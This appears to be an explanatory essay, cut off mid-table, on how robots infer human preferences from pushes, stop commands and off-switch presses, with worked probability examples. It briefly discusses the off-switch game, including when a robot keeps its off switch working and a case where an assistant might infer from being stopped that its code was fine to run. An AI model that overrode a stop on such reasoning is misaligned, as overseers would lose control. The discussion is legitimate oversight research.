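Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup across a table, and its planned path runs over a laptop. As the cup gets close to the laptop, the owner pushes the arm 10 centimetres to the right. People find it hard to coordinate many joints over time but easy to put the arm in one better position, as Zhang and Dragan (2018) explain in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*. But the robot observes only one point on the path the owner had in mind, and must infer the rest.

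The robot interprets the push in three steps. First, it records how far the push moved the arm at that moment. Next, it deforms the rest of its planned path to fit and treats the result as the path the owner wanted. Finally, it compares the features of that path with those of other paths the owner could have produced. The deformation is the grounding, and the comparison needs a choice set. A mistake in the grounding or the choice set can teach the robot something the owner never meant.

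### Spreading one push along the path

Suppose the robot's plan, ξ_r, is a list of eleven positions numbered 0 to 10, and the owner pushes the arm at position 5. Many different paths pass through the new point. Zhang and Dragan pick the one closest to the original that keeps the same start and end:

minimise ½ (ξ − ξ_r)ᵀ A (ξ − ξ_r)

subject to ξ(t) = ξ_r(t) + Δq, ξ(0) = ξ_r(0) and ξ(T) = ξ_r(T)

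Here Δq is the displacement at the pushed position t, T is the last position, and the matrix A defines what "closest" means. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives the solution:

ξ = ξ_r − A⁻¹ [a, 0, …, 0, m, 0, …, 0, b]ᵀ

The number m is in slot t, and a and b are at the two ends. Their values are the ones that make the path meet the three conditions. The inverse of A therefore spreads the push from one position to all the others.

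If A is the identity matrix, only the pushed position moves. If A has 2s on its diagonal and −1s on either side, it penalises changes in displacement from one position to the next, and the push fades in a straight line towards the two ends. Zhang and Dragan call this the velocity norm. They also try a Gaussian curve for A⁻¹, whose width σ determines how far the push spreads. For a push of 10 centimetres at position 5, the three rules move the path by these amounts:

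| Distance from the pushed position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 10 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Velocity norm | 10 cm | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 position | 10 cm | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The velocity norm produces five times as much total displacement along the path as the identity matrix. A learner that uses the velocity norm therefore tends to change its weights more after the same push, and Zhang and Dragan had to give the wider rules a lower learning rate.

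All of these deformed paths end where the original plan ended. Any feature that depends only on the end point has the same value for every alternative, so by the gradient rule a push can't change its weight. Jeon and colleagues show this in a small grid world, where a correction teaches the robot about a rug but nothing about the goal. An owner who pushes the arm because the cup is heading for the wrong table will teach the robot about something else, such as the laptop the arm moved away from.

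### Updating the weights during the task

In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and co-workers published a way for a robot to learn from a push while it is still carrying out the task. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the fuller account. If ξ_h is the deformed path, the robot changes its weights by

w_new = w + α [φ(ξ_h) − φ(ξ_r)]

where α is the learning rate. The robot then plans the best path under the new weights and follows it, so the owner may not need to push again when the arm passes a second laptop.

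This looks like the gradient rule, except that the features of the robot's own path have replaced the average over the choice set. The replacement comes from an approximation. Losey and colleagues start with a set that contains every path the person could have intended:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, w) = exp(w·φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ

The term with λ penalizes human effort, since a person has to push harder to deform the path further. A robot can't compute the integral fast enough to respond to a push, so Losey and colleagues use Laplace's method, which approximates the integral from the shape of the exponent around a single path. They choose the path the robot was already following, which leaves that path as the only alternative in the denominator.

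A standard Boltzmann model of the choice between the two paths would move the weights in the same direction, but the steps would shrink as the robot became more sure that the corrected path was better. The update by Bajcsy and colleagues uses the same step size no matter how sure the robot is.

The approximation also removes the effect of effort. With only the robot's own path in the denominator, the effort term is the same for all weights, so it doesn't affect which weights fit best. With a larger choice set it would matter, because effort explains why people stop pushing when they do. In the earlier one-feature example, a person raised the feature from 0 to +1 when they could have raised it to +2, and the posterior probability that they wanted the feature was only 0.50. Suppose instead that effort grows with the square of the distance, so it subtracts 0.5 from the reward for the smaller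 push and 2 from the reward for the larger one. Not pushing, the smaller push and the larger push are then worth 0, 0.5 and 0 to a person who wants the feature, and 0, −1.5 and −4 to a person who doesn't. The posterior for "wanted" rises to 0.72. A robot that assumes its owner could have pushed much harder should therefore also assume that pushing harder is tiring, or it will mistake a modest push for indifference.

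Losey and colleagues tested how much their approximations worsened performance, using a simulated robot that moved in two dimensions. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the normalised regret was 0.62 with the fast update and 0.55 with a slower calculation that kept probabilities for two possible objectives. The gap is small, but the robot had only one unknown weight to learn in this test, so it couldn't confuse one feature with another.

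### The same push with different alternatives

Most pushes change several features at once. Suppose the right-hand edge of the table is 30 centimetres from the cup's path. A push away from the laptop also moves the cup nearer the edge, and the robot has to work out whether the owner wanted that too. Give it three features, measured where the push happens:

- Clearance is the distance the cup has moved away from the laptop, in units of 10 centimetres, with a maximum of 1 because a cup that far away is safe.
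- Edge is the distance the cup has moved towards the edge, in the same units but with no maximum.
- Tilt is 1 if the push tips the cup and 0 if it doesn't.

The original path scores 0 on all three features. The owner's push scores 1 for clearance, 1 for edge and 0 for tilt. Suppose each weight is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and β is 1. The table shows the robot's posterior probability that the owner wants more of each feature, for different sets of alternatives.

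| Alternatives to the corrected path | More clearance | Nearer the edge | More tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original path | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Noisy variants of the corrected path | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| The original path and noisy variants | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| All pushes up to 30 cm to the right, with or without tipping the cup | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

If the robot treats the original path as the only alternative, it can't tell whether the owner wanted more clearance or wanted the cup nearer the edge, because both rose by one unit. It concludes that the owner probably likes having the cup near the edge. Jeon and colleagues' "improvement" model also treats the original path as the only alternative. The update by Bajcsy and colleagues has the same problem, since it raises both weights by α.

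If the robot considers all pushes up to 30 centimetres, it reaches the opposite conclusion about the edge. Pushes of 20 and 30 centimetres would have taken the cup nearer the edge without making the laptop any safer, but the owner didn't make them. The owner also kept the cup level when they could have tipped it, so this robot learns something about tilt even though the push didn't change the cup's tilt.

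In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) have the robot generate random smooth variations of the corrected part of the path, so they don't need to list the pushes a person could have made. The robot learns a reward that scores the correction above both these variations and the original segment. The table uses three variants, with the cup 10 centimetres further left, 10 centimetres further right, or tipped, and averages the log probability over them, as Mehta and Losey's training rule does. The left and right variants nearly cancel out for the edge feature, so the variants alone give it almost even odds. The comparison with the original path brings the probability back up to 0.66. Their method is therefore slightly less likely than a plain comparison to mistake this side effect for something the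 person wanted, but it still does.

None of these sets is correct for every owner. If the owner was at full stretch and couldn't have pushed further than 10 centimetres, the stopping point gives no evidence about how the owner feels about the edge, and the robot that assumed pushes of 30 centimetres has no basis for inferring a dislike of it. The phrase "all possible pushes" is also ambiguous. If the robot adds pushes of up to 30 centimetres to the left, which take the cup further over the laptop, the probability for the edge feature rises from 0.25 to 0.46.

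Mehta and Losey tested their method with 15 people and a real arm. Each person taught one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping the arm away from the user, or scooping and then pouring. They gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two sets of preferences, and the robot learned a neural network reward without a list of features. The baselines were a method that imitates people's actions, a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and a method designed for Atari games that combines demonstrations and preferences. Mehta and Losey's robot had lower regret than all three on the task of keeping away from the user, and lower regret than the last two baselines on the other tasks (p < .05). The baselines used other combinations of feedback and other learning methods, so the results don't show how much the noisy alternatives contributed.

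### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues deal with side effects by changing the update instead of the choice set. They assume that a person means to change one feature at a time, and that this is the feature the push changed most. The robot updates that feature's weight and leaves the others unchanged.

They first tried this on a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. A robot that updated all its weights wrongly inferred that the person wanted the cup near them, which the person then had to undo. The person corrected this robot in 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically.

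Losey and colleagues also ran two studies with people and a seven-jointed arm. The first, with 10 people, tested whether a robot should learn from pushes at all. The arm made a different mistake in each of three tasks: tipping the cup, carrying it too high, and passing over a laptop. The researchers chose the right behaviour, showed it to the participants, and asked them to correct the arm with as little interaction as possible. The baseline was impedance control, in which the arm gives way like a spring when someone pushes it and then returns to its original plan.

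Participants pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time than the baseline, and its behaviour was closer to what the researchers had specified (p < .0001 for each measure). On a seven-point scale, they gave it 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the baseline. They rated it no more predictable than the baseline (4.7 compared with 4.9). One participant said that the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" when pushed hard enough. This is good evidence that a robot should learn from pushes instead of ignoring them. It doesn't show that the robot can identify which feature a push was about, because each task had only one unknown weight.

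In the second study, 12 people compared the two update rules. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, the robot that updated one weight at a time finished with weights closer to the right ones (p < .0001). When only the height was wrong, this robot was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but worse at learning the height (p < .001). This may be because some pushes meant to lower the arm tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot counted them as corrections to the angle.

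In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what it had learned. How long and how hard people pushed didn't differ significantly between the two rules. Losey and colleagues had told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so people without that explanation might have pushed differently.

The rule can also choose the wrong feature. If the owner in the laptop example pushes the arm 20 centimetres instead of 10, clearance still rises by only one unit, but the cup moves two units closer to the edge. The robot will then raise the weight on the edge and learn nothing about the laptop. Losey and colleagues scale their features to be equally sensitive. This makes the error less likely but can't rule it out, because the largest effect of a push may not be the one the person wanted.

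### Spreading a push too far

All the probabilities in the table above assume that the robot has correctly worked out which path the owner meant. If the grounding is wrong, a better choice set won't help. Suppose a vase stands just to the right of the path at position 8. The owner pushes the arm at position 5 to avoid the laptop, expecting it to return to its path afterwards. The velocity norm also moves position 8 by 4 centimetres, so the robot compares its plan with a path that passes closer to the vase and concludes that the owner wanted that path.

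A narrower deformation avoids that mistake but can cause another. With the identity matrix, the arm jumps 10 centimetres to the right at position 5 and then straight back. If the robot measures roughness as the sum of the squared sideways steps, this path scores 200. The velocity norm produces ten steps of 2 centimetres, which score 40. A robot that has roughness as a feature would therefore treat the push as five times as much evidence that its owner likes jerky motion as it would with the velocity norm.

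Zhang and Dragan compared the rules in simulated rooms. They used 25 random layouts for each combination of number of object types and number of objects per type. A simulated user corrected the robot's path at the point where it was furthest from the best path. In rooms with few objects, rules that spread the push widely led to better paths. In cluttered rooms, narrower rules did better, because wide deformations also changed the path's distance from objects that the correction wasn't meant to address.

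They then asked people to teach a real arm to keep a cup close to the table, over the table and away from a laptop. Participants corrected the arm up to five times with each of two rules, the identity matrix and the velocity norm, and rated how closely the deformed path matched what they had in mind. The velocity norm often received higher ratings, especially in the uncluttered scene, and the robot also learned better with it. The study used only two scenes, but the simulations support the same conclusion. The best interpretation of a push seems to depend on what is nearby, so a robot that uses one fixed matrix will sometimes misinterpret its owner's pushes.

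### Several pushes that belong together

A robot can also misinterpret pushes by considering each one separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The owner wants the bag on the dry side, without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the dry side squeezes or stretches the bag a little until the owner has moved the second arm to match. A robot that interprets the first push separately from the second will conclude that the owner doesn't mind the bag being squeezed or stretched.

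If the robot waits and looks only at the final path, it can't learn anything during the task, and the path may still be misleading. Because the owner can't correct both arms at once, the robot holds the bag properly in some parts of the path and avoids the obstacles in others, but no part shows everything the owner wants.

Li and colleagues instead treat the whole sequence as one choice. For a sequence of K pushes, they define a score under each possible reward:

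D = Σ αᴷ⁻ⁱ R(ξᵢ) − γ Σ ‖aᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ is the i-th push, R(ξᵢ) is the reward of the path after it, and the sums run over all K pushes. The factor α gives earlier pushes less weight, and γ sets how much effort lowers the score. The robot compares this score with the highest score possible with any K pushes under the same reward. It favors rewards under which the person's actual sequence was close to the best available. Even the best sequence for protecting the bag must squeeze or stretch it briefly, so a small squeeze no longer counts against the reward for protecting the bag. A reward under which some of the pushes were unnecessary scores badly, because the person would have wasted effort.

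Finding the best sequence is slow, since the robot must consider the timing of the pushes as well as their force. Li and colleagues do this before the task starts. For each candidate reward, they sample the times of the pushes at random and then optimise the forces.

They tested the method online with 15 people, who used arrow keys to correct simulated robots, and in person with nine people and two real arms. In the online task with a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections, because people could correct the robot almost perfectly. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the sequence was much more informative.

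In the grocery task, each of the nine people gave five sequences of corrections, and the robot had to pick the right reward from three candidates. It did so 82% of the time when it used the whole sequence, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each push as independent. The last result is no better than chance, which is 33%. Li and colleagues chose a task in which a single push can't fix everything, and they supplied a short list that contained the right reward, so the gap is likely to be smaller in simpler tasks.

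Bajcsy and colleagues' update also uses the independent method. Adding up the changes from successive pushes might cancel some of the errors, since the second push restores the bag's shape. But their robot replans after every update, so it may already be following a plan that squeezes the bag by the time the owner reaches the other arm.

### Pushes that no known feature explains

So far the robot has had a feature for whatever the owner cared about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers what happens when that feature is missing. If the robot has a feature for the cup's height but none for the laptop, the owner's sideways push may still change the height slightly, and an ordinary learner will adjust the weight on height to account for the push.

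Bobu and colleagues observe that such a push is a poor way to achieve anything the robot knows about. A person who wanted the cup lower would have pushed down. Their *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the idea to demonstrations and gives a general method in which the robot infers β together with the weights instead of fixing it. If β comes out low for every reward the robot can represent, the robot concludes that none of them explains the push well. It then changes its weights very little, because β multiplies the entire gradient rule.

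For example, suppose height is the robot's only feature, and it assumes the owner could have pushed the arm up, down, left or right. An upward push raises the height by one unit, a downward push lowers it by one, and the sideways pushes don't change it. The owner pushes to the right. The probability of this push is the same whether the owner wants the cup higher or lower, so only β can explain it better or worse. Starting from equal odds on three values of β, the robot's beliefs change like this:

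| β | Probability of a push to the right | Posterior after one push | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

The robot has almost ruled out a careful owner who cares only about height. A low β here means that the owner's behaviour looks random to a robot that lacks the right feature, even if the owner is careful.

A missing feature and a wrong choice set can look alike, but they are different faults. If a feature is missing, none of the rewards the robot considers is right, even if its choice set is correct. A robot with the wrong choice set may be considering the right reward, but it compares the push with the wrong alternatives. If a wall of boxes lets the owner push only to the right, a robot that assumes four directions will infer the same low β as in the table, although the owner may have wanted to lower the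 cup. Adding a feature for the laptop wouldn't fix this error, because the robot would still assume that the owner could push in all four directions.

A robot that assumes the wrong choice set may also infer a high β. In the earlier one-feature reversal, the person's choice fitted the wrong reward very well, so a robot that inferred β would have become more confident in that reward.

The test can also fail when a feature is missing. Suppose the robot has a feature for the edge of the table but none for the laptop. With the same four directions and a β of 3, a person who wants the cup near the edge will push to the right with probability 0.91. The robot can therefore attribute a push to the right to the edge when the person made it because of the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to be worse when the robot has a richer set of possible rewards, because one of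 them is more likely to fit any single push. They suggest that the robot needs many varied corrections, enough that no single reward can explain them all.

Another way to avoid the problem is to learn a reward without a fixed list of features, as Mehta and Losey do. They compared their method with two that rely on features, using simulated people who gave one demonstration and 19 corrections to a real arm. One of the two methods works from a list of features assumed to be complete, and the other collects extra demonstrations to learn any that are missing. When the robot had all the features, Mehta and Losey's method did no better than the other two and sometimes did worse. When the robot lacked the feature for the laptop or for the angle of the cup, their method had lower regret than both (p < .05).

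### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes a way to keep the features from changing together. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the objects around it, until the motion is acceptable. If the owner slides the laptop 10 centimetres to the left, the cup gains clearance but is no closer to the edge of the table, and the arm's posture and path length stay the same.

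In the three-feature example, a robot that compares only the original and edited scenes would give "more clearance" a posterior probability of 0.73 and leave the edge and tilt at 0.50 each. When the owner pushed the arm, the same simple comparison gave clearance and the edge 0.69 each. With the edit, the robot can therefore distinguish clearance from the edge without a larger choice set or any assumption about how far the owner could have pushed.

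Ngui and colleagues built FERRET, a system that learns from either kind of correction. It uses traces, sequences that run from a bad situation to a better one, such as the arm moving away from the laptop or the laptop moving out from under the arm. In one test, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid stood next to a laptop that it did. When the traces showed the arm moving, none of their models learned that only the laptop mattered. When the traces showed the laptop moving instead, a model that measures the arm's position relative to each object learned something close to the right answer. Two models based on graphs of the scene learned to avoid too wide an area, and an earlier method designed for traces of the arm failed to associate the penalty with the laptop.

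The researchers generated all the traces themselves and repeated each test with five random seeds. They plan a user study of how people choose between moving the robot and moving the objects, but haven't run it yet. Real edits may be harder to interpret than the ones they generated. An owner who moves a laptop away from the arm may also be moving it away from a glass of water, or closer to a socket, and a robot that considers relations between objects would have to infer which of these the owner cared about. People are also limited in what they can rearrange. If the laptop is chained to the desk, the owner may move the lamp beside it to make room for the arm, and a robot that assumes they could have moved anything will wrongly infer that they were worried about the lamp.

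## Pressing the off switch or saying stop

An owner who pushes a robot arm shows it at least part of a better path. If there is no time for that, or the robot is on the far side of the room, the owner may only be able to hit a button or shout. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that the robot learns from a stop only that it should not carry on, not what it should do instead. To learn more, it has to compare what the owner expected to happen after the stop with what they expected to happen without it.

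### A press as evidence

The idea that a robot can learn from its off switch comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game's single round, a robot considers an action worth U to a person. Only the person knows U, an assumption that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps when it recasts the game. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action, which yields U, or presses the switch, which yields 0. A rational person presses when U is below zero, so the robot can infer from a press that the action would have done harm.

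Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working as long as it is unsure about U, the value of its action to the person, and the person chooses well enough. Both this reason and the robot's ability to learn about U from a press depend on a link between the press and U. Lightning is as likely to cut the power when the action is good as when it is bad, so a power cut caused by lightning is no evidence about the action. A press by a toddler alone in a self-driving car is closer to a lightning strike than to a rational adult's press, and the paper calls it irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

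Most people fall in between, and under the Boltzmann rule they press with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βU)). (The paper's β is the reciprocal of this one, so in the paper, zero means perfectly rational.) Suppose a robot assigns an 80% probability to its action being worth 5 and a 20% probability to its being worth −5. If β is 0.5 and the person presses, the robot should become 75% sure that the action is worth −5.

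### Off, or carry on

A household robot carries out a plan over many steps. Jeon and colleagues note that earlier work hadn't spelled out how such a robot might learn a reward function from a press. They keep the game's two options but ground them in whole trajectories, as described earlier: the robot's plan, ξ_R, for "do nothing", and the path so far followed by standing still, ξ_off, for "off". The probability of a press is then

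P(off | r) = exp(β r(ξ_off)) / [exp(β r(ξ_off)) + exp(β r(ξ_R))]

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

P(off | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(β [r(ξ_R) − r(ξ_off)]))

The reward function now appears only as a difference between two numbers. Any two reward functions that give the same difference make the press equally likely, so the robot can't use the press to choose between them.

For example, suppose β is 0.5, reaching the goal is worth 5 and stopping short of it is worth 0. The planned path crosses a patch of lava. If the penalty for crossing lava is 10, the plan is worth −5 and the owner presses the off switch with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)), or 0.92. If there is no penalty, the plan is worth 5 and the probability of a press is 0.08. A robot that starts out treating the two cases as equally likely will therefore assign probability 0.92 to the penalty of 10 after a press.

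This robot already knew what the goal was worth. If it also starts with even odds on whether the goal is worth 5 or nothing, the same press puts the probability that lava is worth −10 at only 0.77 and lowers the probability that the goal is worth 5 to 0.40. Under the gradient rule, the press moves the weights in the direction φ(ξ_off) − φ(ξ_R). The plan contained both the lava and the goal, so the robot lowers its estimate of the value of both. It can partly separate their values by trying another route. If it goes round the lava and the owner lets it finish, the two probabilities become 0.81 and 0.55.

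If the reward adds up step by step, the difference also leaves out the past, because the path so far contributes the same amount to both options. When an owner hits the switch because the robot has just knocked over a vase, the robot will lower its estimate of the reward for whatever it was about to do next, rather than for knocking over vases.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes emergency stops as a supplement, because a press carries too little information to teach a reward model on its own. Some robots have still learned a lot from stops without inferring a reward. In *LaND* (2020), Kahn, Abbeel and Levine trained a pavement robot to predict which actions would lead its human monitor to disengage it, and to avoid those actions. The robot navigated real pavements better this way than with the imitation and reinforcement learning methods they tested for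 comparison.

This approach depends on how often the person intervenes. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the person stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. If the person stops only one particular mistake, many policies avoid it, including useless ones. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid stops kept the lander away from the ground. Their own method, which also stays close to the robot's initial policy, landed it. That initial policy already contained some information about the task.

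### When the person expects a different path

The owner of a household robot usually has to guess what it is going to do, but the models so far assume the owner knows. In the off-switch game, the robot announces its action, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave uncertainty about the robot's plans to future work. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also assumes that the person can see the planned trajectory before choosing where to stop it.

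Suppose the lava costs 10, and the robot knows this but is unsure about the goal. It plans to go round the lava. From where the owner is standing it seems to be heading straight in, so they compare a path worth −5 with a stop worth 0, and press with probability 0.92. The robot has to decide what "do nothing" stood for:

| What "do nothing" stands for | Probability of a press if the goal is worth 5 | If the goal is worth nothing | Posterior for "worth nothing" |
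|---|---|---|---|
| The real plan, round the lava | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| The path the owner expected, through the lava | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Either path, with even odds on which one the owner expected | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If the robot takes "do nothing" to mean its real plan, the owner seems to the robot to have turned down a safe trip to the goal, and it assigns a probability of 0.87 to the goal being worthless. The only error is in the grounding, since the choice set is correct and the robot observed the press correctly. If the owner makes the same mistake three times, the probability rises above 0.99.

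The robot may then give up on the goal and stay where it is. No later press can correct it, because a robot that plans to stay put follows the same path whether the person presses the off switch or does nothing. A press is therefore equally likely under every reward function.

Accounting for the effort of pressing doesn't help. Subtracting 2 units for the owner's effort raises the posterior for "worth nothing" to 0.90, because a person who wanted the goal would have had even less reason to press the switch.

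The repair is to ground inaction in the path the owner expected, just as Jeon and colleagues ground a scolding. This lowers the probability in the table to 0.52, so the robot's opinion of the goal barely changes. If the robot is also unsure about the lava, the repair lets it learn something true from the press, and its probability for "lava costs 10" rises from 0.50 to 0.77. When "do nothing" means the robot's real plan, the press can't affect that belief, because neither option touches any lava.

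A robot rarely knows what its owner expected, but it doesn't have to be certain. If it allows a 10% chance that the owner expected the lava, the posterior for "worth nothing" is 0.77 instead of 0.87. The robot could guess that people expect it to keep going in its current direction, or display its route so that the path they expect is closer to the real one.

People do misjudge what a robot is about to do. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experienced operator stepped in because a robot was exploring inefficiently. The operator later said it looked as if the system would have gone back to the most efficient task had they waited longer. A robot that compared the intervention with its real plan would infer that the operator disliked the efficient behaviour it was about to resume.

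### When the person and the robot see different things

A mistaken expectation is one case of a broader problem, in which the person and the robot have different information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extend the original game to cover this problem in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They study when a robot should defer to a person, not what it should learn from a press, but their main example has a clear implication for learning.

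A person wants an assistant to delete some files. Their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on one version only, either legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. If the assistant asks before running the code, a person who can't see it has to go by the average:

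| Person's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code | Average | Person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 | −1 | Switch off |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 | +2 | Let it run |

The person makes the right choice on both systems when the code is modern, but they stop legacy code on the system where it would have worked and let it run on the system where it fails. Even though the person is perfectly rational, their pressing the off switch on legacy code is a reliable sign that the code was worth running.

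Suppose the assistant has legacy code, sees a press, and wants to know whether running the code would have been worth +3 or −1. With β again at 0.5, it gives −1 a probability of 0.77 if it assumes the person compared the code's true value with 0, but gives +3 a probability of 0.70 if it assumes the person compared the average with 0. In general, a press reflects what the person expected from the action given what they had seen, so before comparing the two options, the robot should average over everything the person couldn't see.

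The person might also learn from being asked. In the best joint strategy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A person who knows this can infer that any code the assistant asks about is modern, so a press correctly signals harm. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.75. But people may not reason this way. Garber and colleagues also analyse a person who ignores what the question implies, and they cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about each other. An assistant that assumes the person has made this inference may therefore misread the answer.

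Their results suggest that sharing information is a good remedy if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, because there is then a best strategy in which it always defers. If it can't share everything, giving it a slightly larger set of messages sometimes makes it defer less under the best strategy. The model assumes a rational person, a single round and no penalty for asking, so it isn't a forecast of how real assistants will behave.

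It also shows why a robot should keep obedience separate from learning. An assistant that interprets the press correctly would conclude that the legacy code was fine to run, and might run it for that reason. It could instead stop at once and use that interpretation only to avoid learning something false about what the person wants.

### Where a stop leaves the robot

The assumed result of stopping can be wrong too. In Jeon and colleagues' grounding, a stopped robot stays where it is until time runs out. This is harmless on an empty floor, but suppose the owner presses the off switch a moment too late, when the robot has just rolled into the lava. Each step in lava has a reward of −2, and the crossing takes five steps, so the total is still −10. With ten steps left, carrying on is worth −5, while standing in the lava is worth −20.

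An owner who minds lava would choose the second option with a probability of about 0.0006, compared with 0.08 for an owner who doesn't mind it. If the robot starts from even odds, the press makes it 99% sure that lava is harmless, because its owner apparently chose to leave it there.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* uses a different grounding, in which a stop ends the trajectory and nothing afterwards counts. If "off" is worth 0 from the press onwards, the robot in the lava gives "lava costs 10" a probability of 0.92. The paper's choice set also contains every possible stopping time, so the timing of the press is also informative.

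This grounding makes sense if the owner was about to lift the robot out. It would be wrong for a robot that stops in front of a fire exit, or an arm that stops with someone's hand beneath it, because the harm grows the longer the robot stays there. As with "do nothing", the robot should base the grounding on what the owner expected to happen next, including anything the owner planned to do.

Some robot arms lose their grip when the power goes off. Suppose an arm carrying a cup is about to hit a lamp, the goal is again worth 5, and a broken cup costs 4. An owner who presses the switch knowing that the cup will fall must care a lot about avoiding the collision, so the robot should give "the collision costs 10" a probability of 98%, compared with 92% if the arm kept its grip. If the owner doesn't press, the robot should be more cautious about treating this as approval. It should give "the collision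 costs nothing" a probability of 72%, compared with 92% if the arm kept its grip, because the owner may have let the arm hit the lamp to save the cup.

By contrast, an owner who doesn't know about the grip expected the cup to stay in the gripper, so the press is no evidence that they are willing to break cups.

The owner may also want only to pause the robot. Suppose the phone rings and the owner stops a noisy robot that was on a safe path to the goal, intending to restart it after the call. The robot has no feature for noise. If it models "off" as staying put for good, it again assigns a probability of 0.87 to "the goal is worth nothing". If it models "off" as finishing later, with a penalty of 1 for the delay, that probability is 0.50. Continuing and stopping then both reach the goal, so its value cancels, as it does when a push leaves the end of a path unchanged.

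Pressing a single off button could mean either pausing a robot or ending it permanently, but separate buttons remove that ambiguity. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot with one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. The person can undo only the pause. The paper uses the buttons to study how much power the robot leaves the person, not to infer a reward. A reward learner with the same buttons could give each one its own grounding, and would learn more from a press of the destroy button if the person could have pressed pause instead.

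### Accidents and precautions

Someone may press the switch by mistake. The two-option model treats every press as a choice, so it counts an accident as a bad decision. If the plan was worth 5, the probability of a press under the model is 0.08 when β is 0.5, 0.007 when β is 1, and 0.00005 when β is 2. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β increases.

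A simple protection against accidental presses is to assume that some fraction of runs, such as 5%, end in a press whatever the plan is. In the first lava example, this lowers the probability of "lava costs 10" from 0.92 to 0.88, so the robot still learns almost as much from a deliberate press. The probability of a press also can't fall below 0.05 under any reward function, so a single accident can shift the odds against the true reward by a factor of at most 20, however large β is.

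The right fraction probably differs between people and switches. The same paper estimates β by telling people the reward for a task and then having them give feedback, five pieces for each of four reward functions. Researchers could also count accidental presses this way, but they would need a longer session, because 20 pieces of feedback are too few to measure something that happens in one run out of 20.

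Deliberate interventions can be poor choices as well. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to teleoperate robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and took over when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. Only 52–70% of their corrections were better than the action the robot would have taken. A stop may be easier to judge than a takeover, but these results suggest that a robot shouldn't assume a high β just because someone intervened on purpose.

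A precautionary press is reasonable but can look like a mistake. Suppose the owner thinks the arm has a one-in-three chance of breaking a window, which would be a loss of 30. The expected loss is 10, so the owner presses with probability 0.92, as with the lava. A 1% chance of a loss of 1,000 would give the same probability. The machine can therefore infer from the press at most the product of the chance and the loss.

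The formula can handle this because "do nothing" can stand for a probability distribution over trajectories, but that distribution has to use the owner's estimate of the odds. If the robot is certain it will miss the window and uses its own odds, it will wrongly conclude that the owner doesn't care about the goal. If it instead assumes the owner was certain of a collision, it will infer that the penalty for hitting a window is about 10, a third of the true value, and will take too many risks near windows.

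### The word "stop"

The spoken word "stop" may bring the robot to the same halt as the button, but a person who can speak has more options. They could have said "slow down" or "left". Suppose the robot is heading into lava that costs 10, and the owner knows it. "Left" would take it round the lava to the goal, while "slow down" would take it through the lava at a lower speed, with the same result as saying nothing. The table shows what the robot infers about the goal, again with a β of 0.5 and even prior odds:

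| What the owner could have done | Probability of a stop if the goal is worth 5 | If the goal is worth nothing | Posterior for "worth nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
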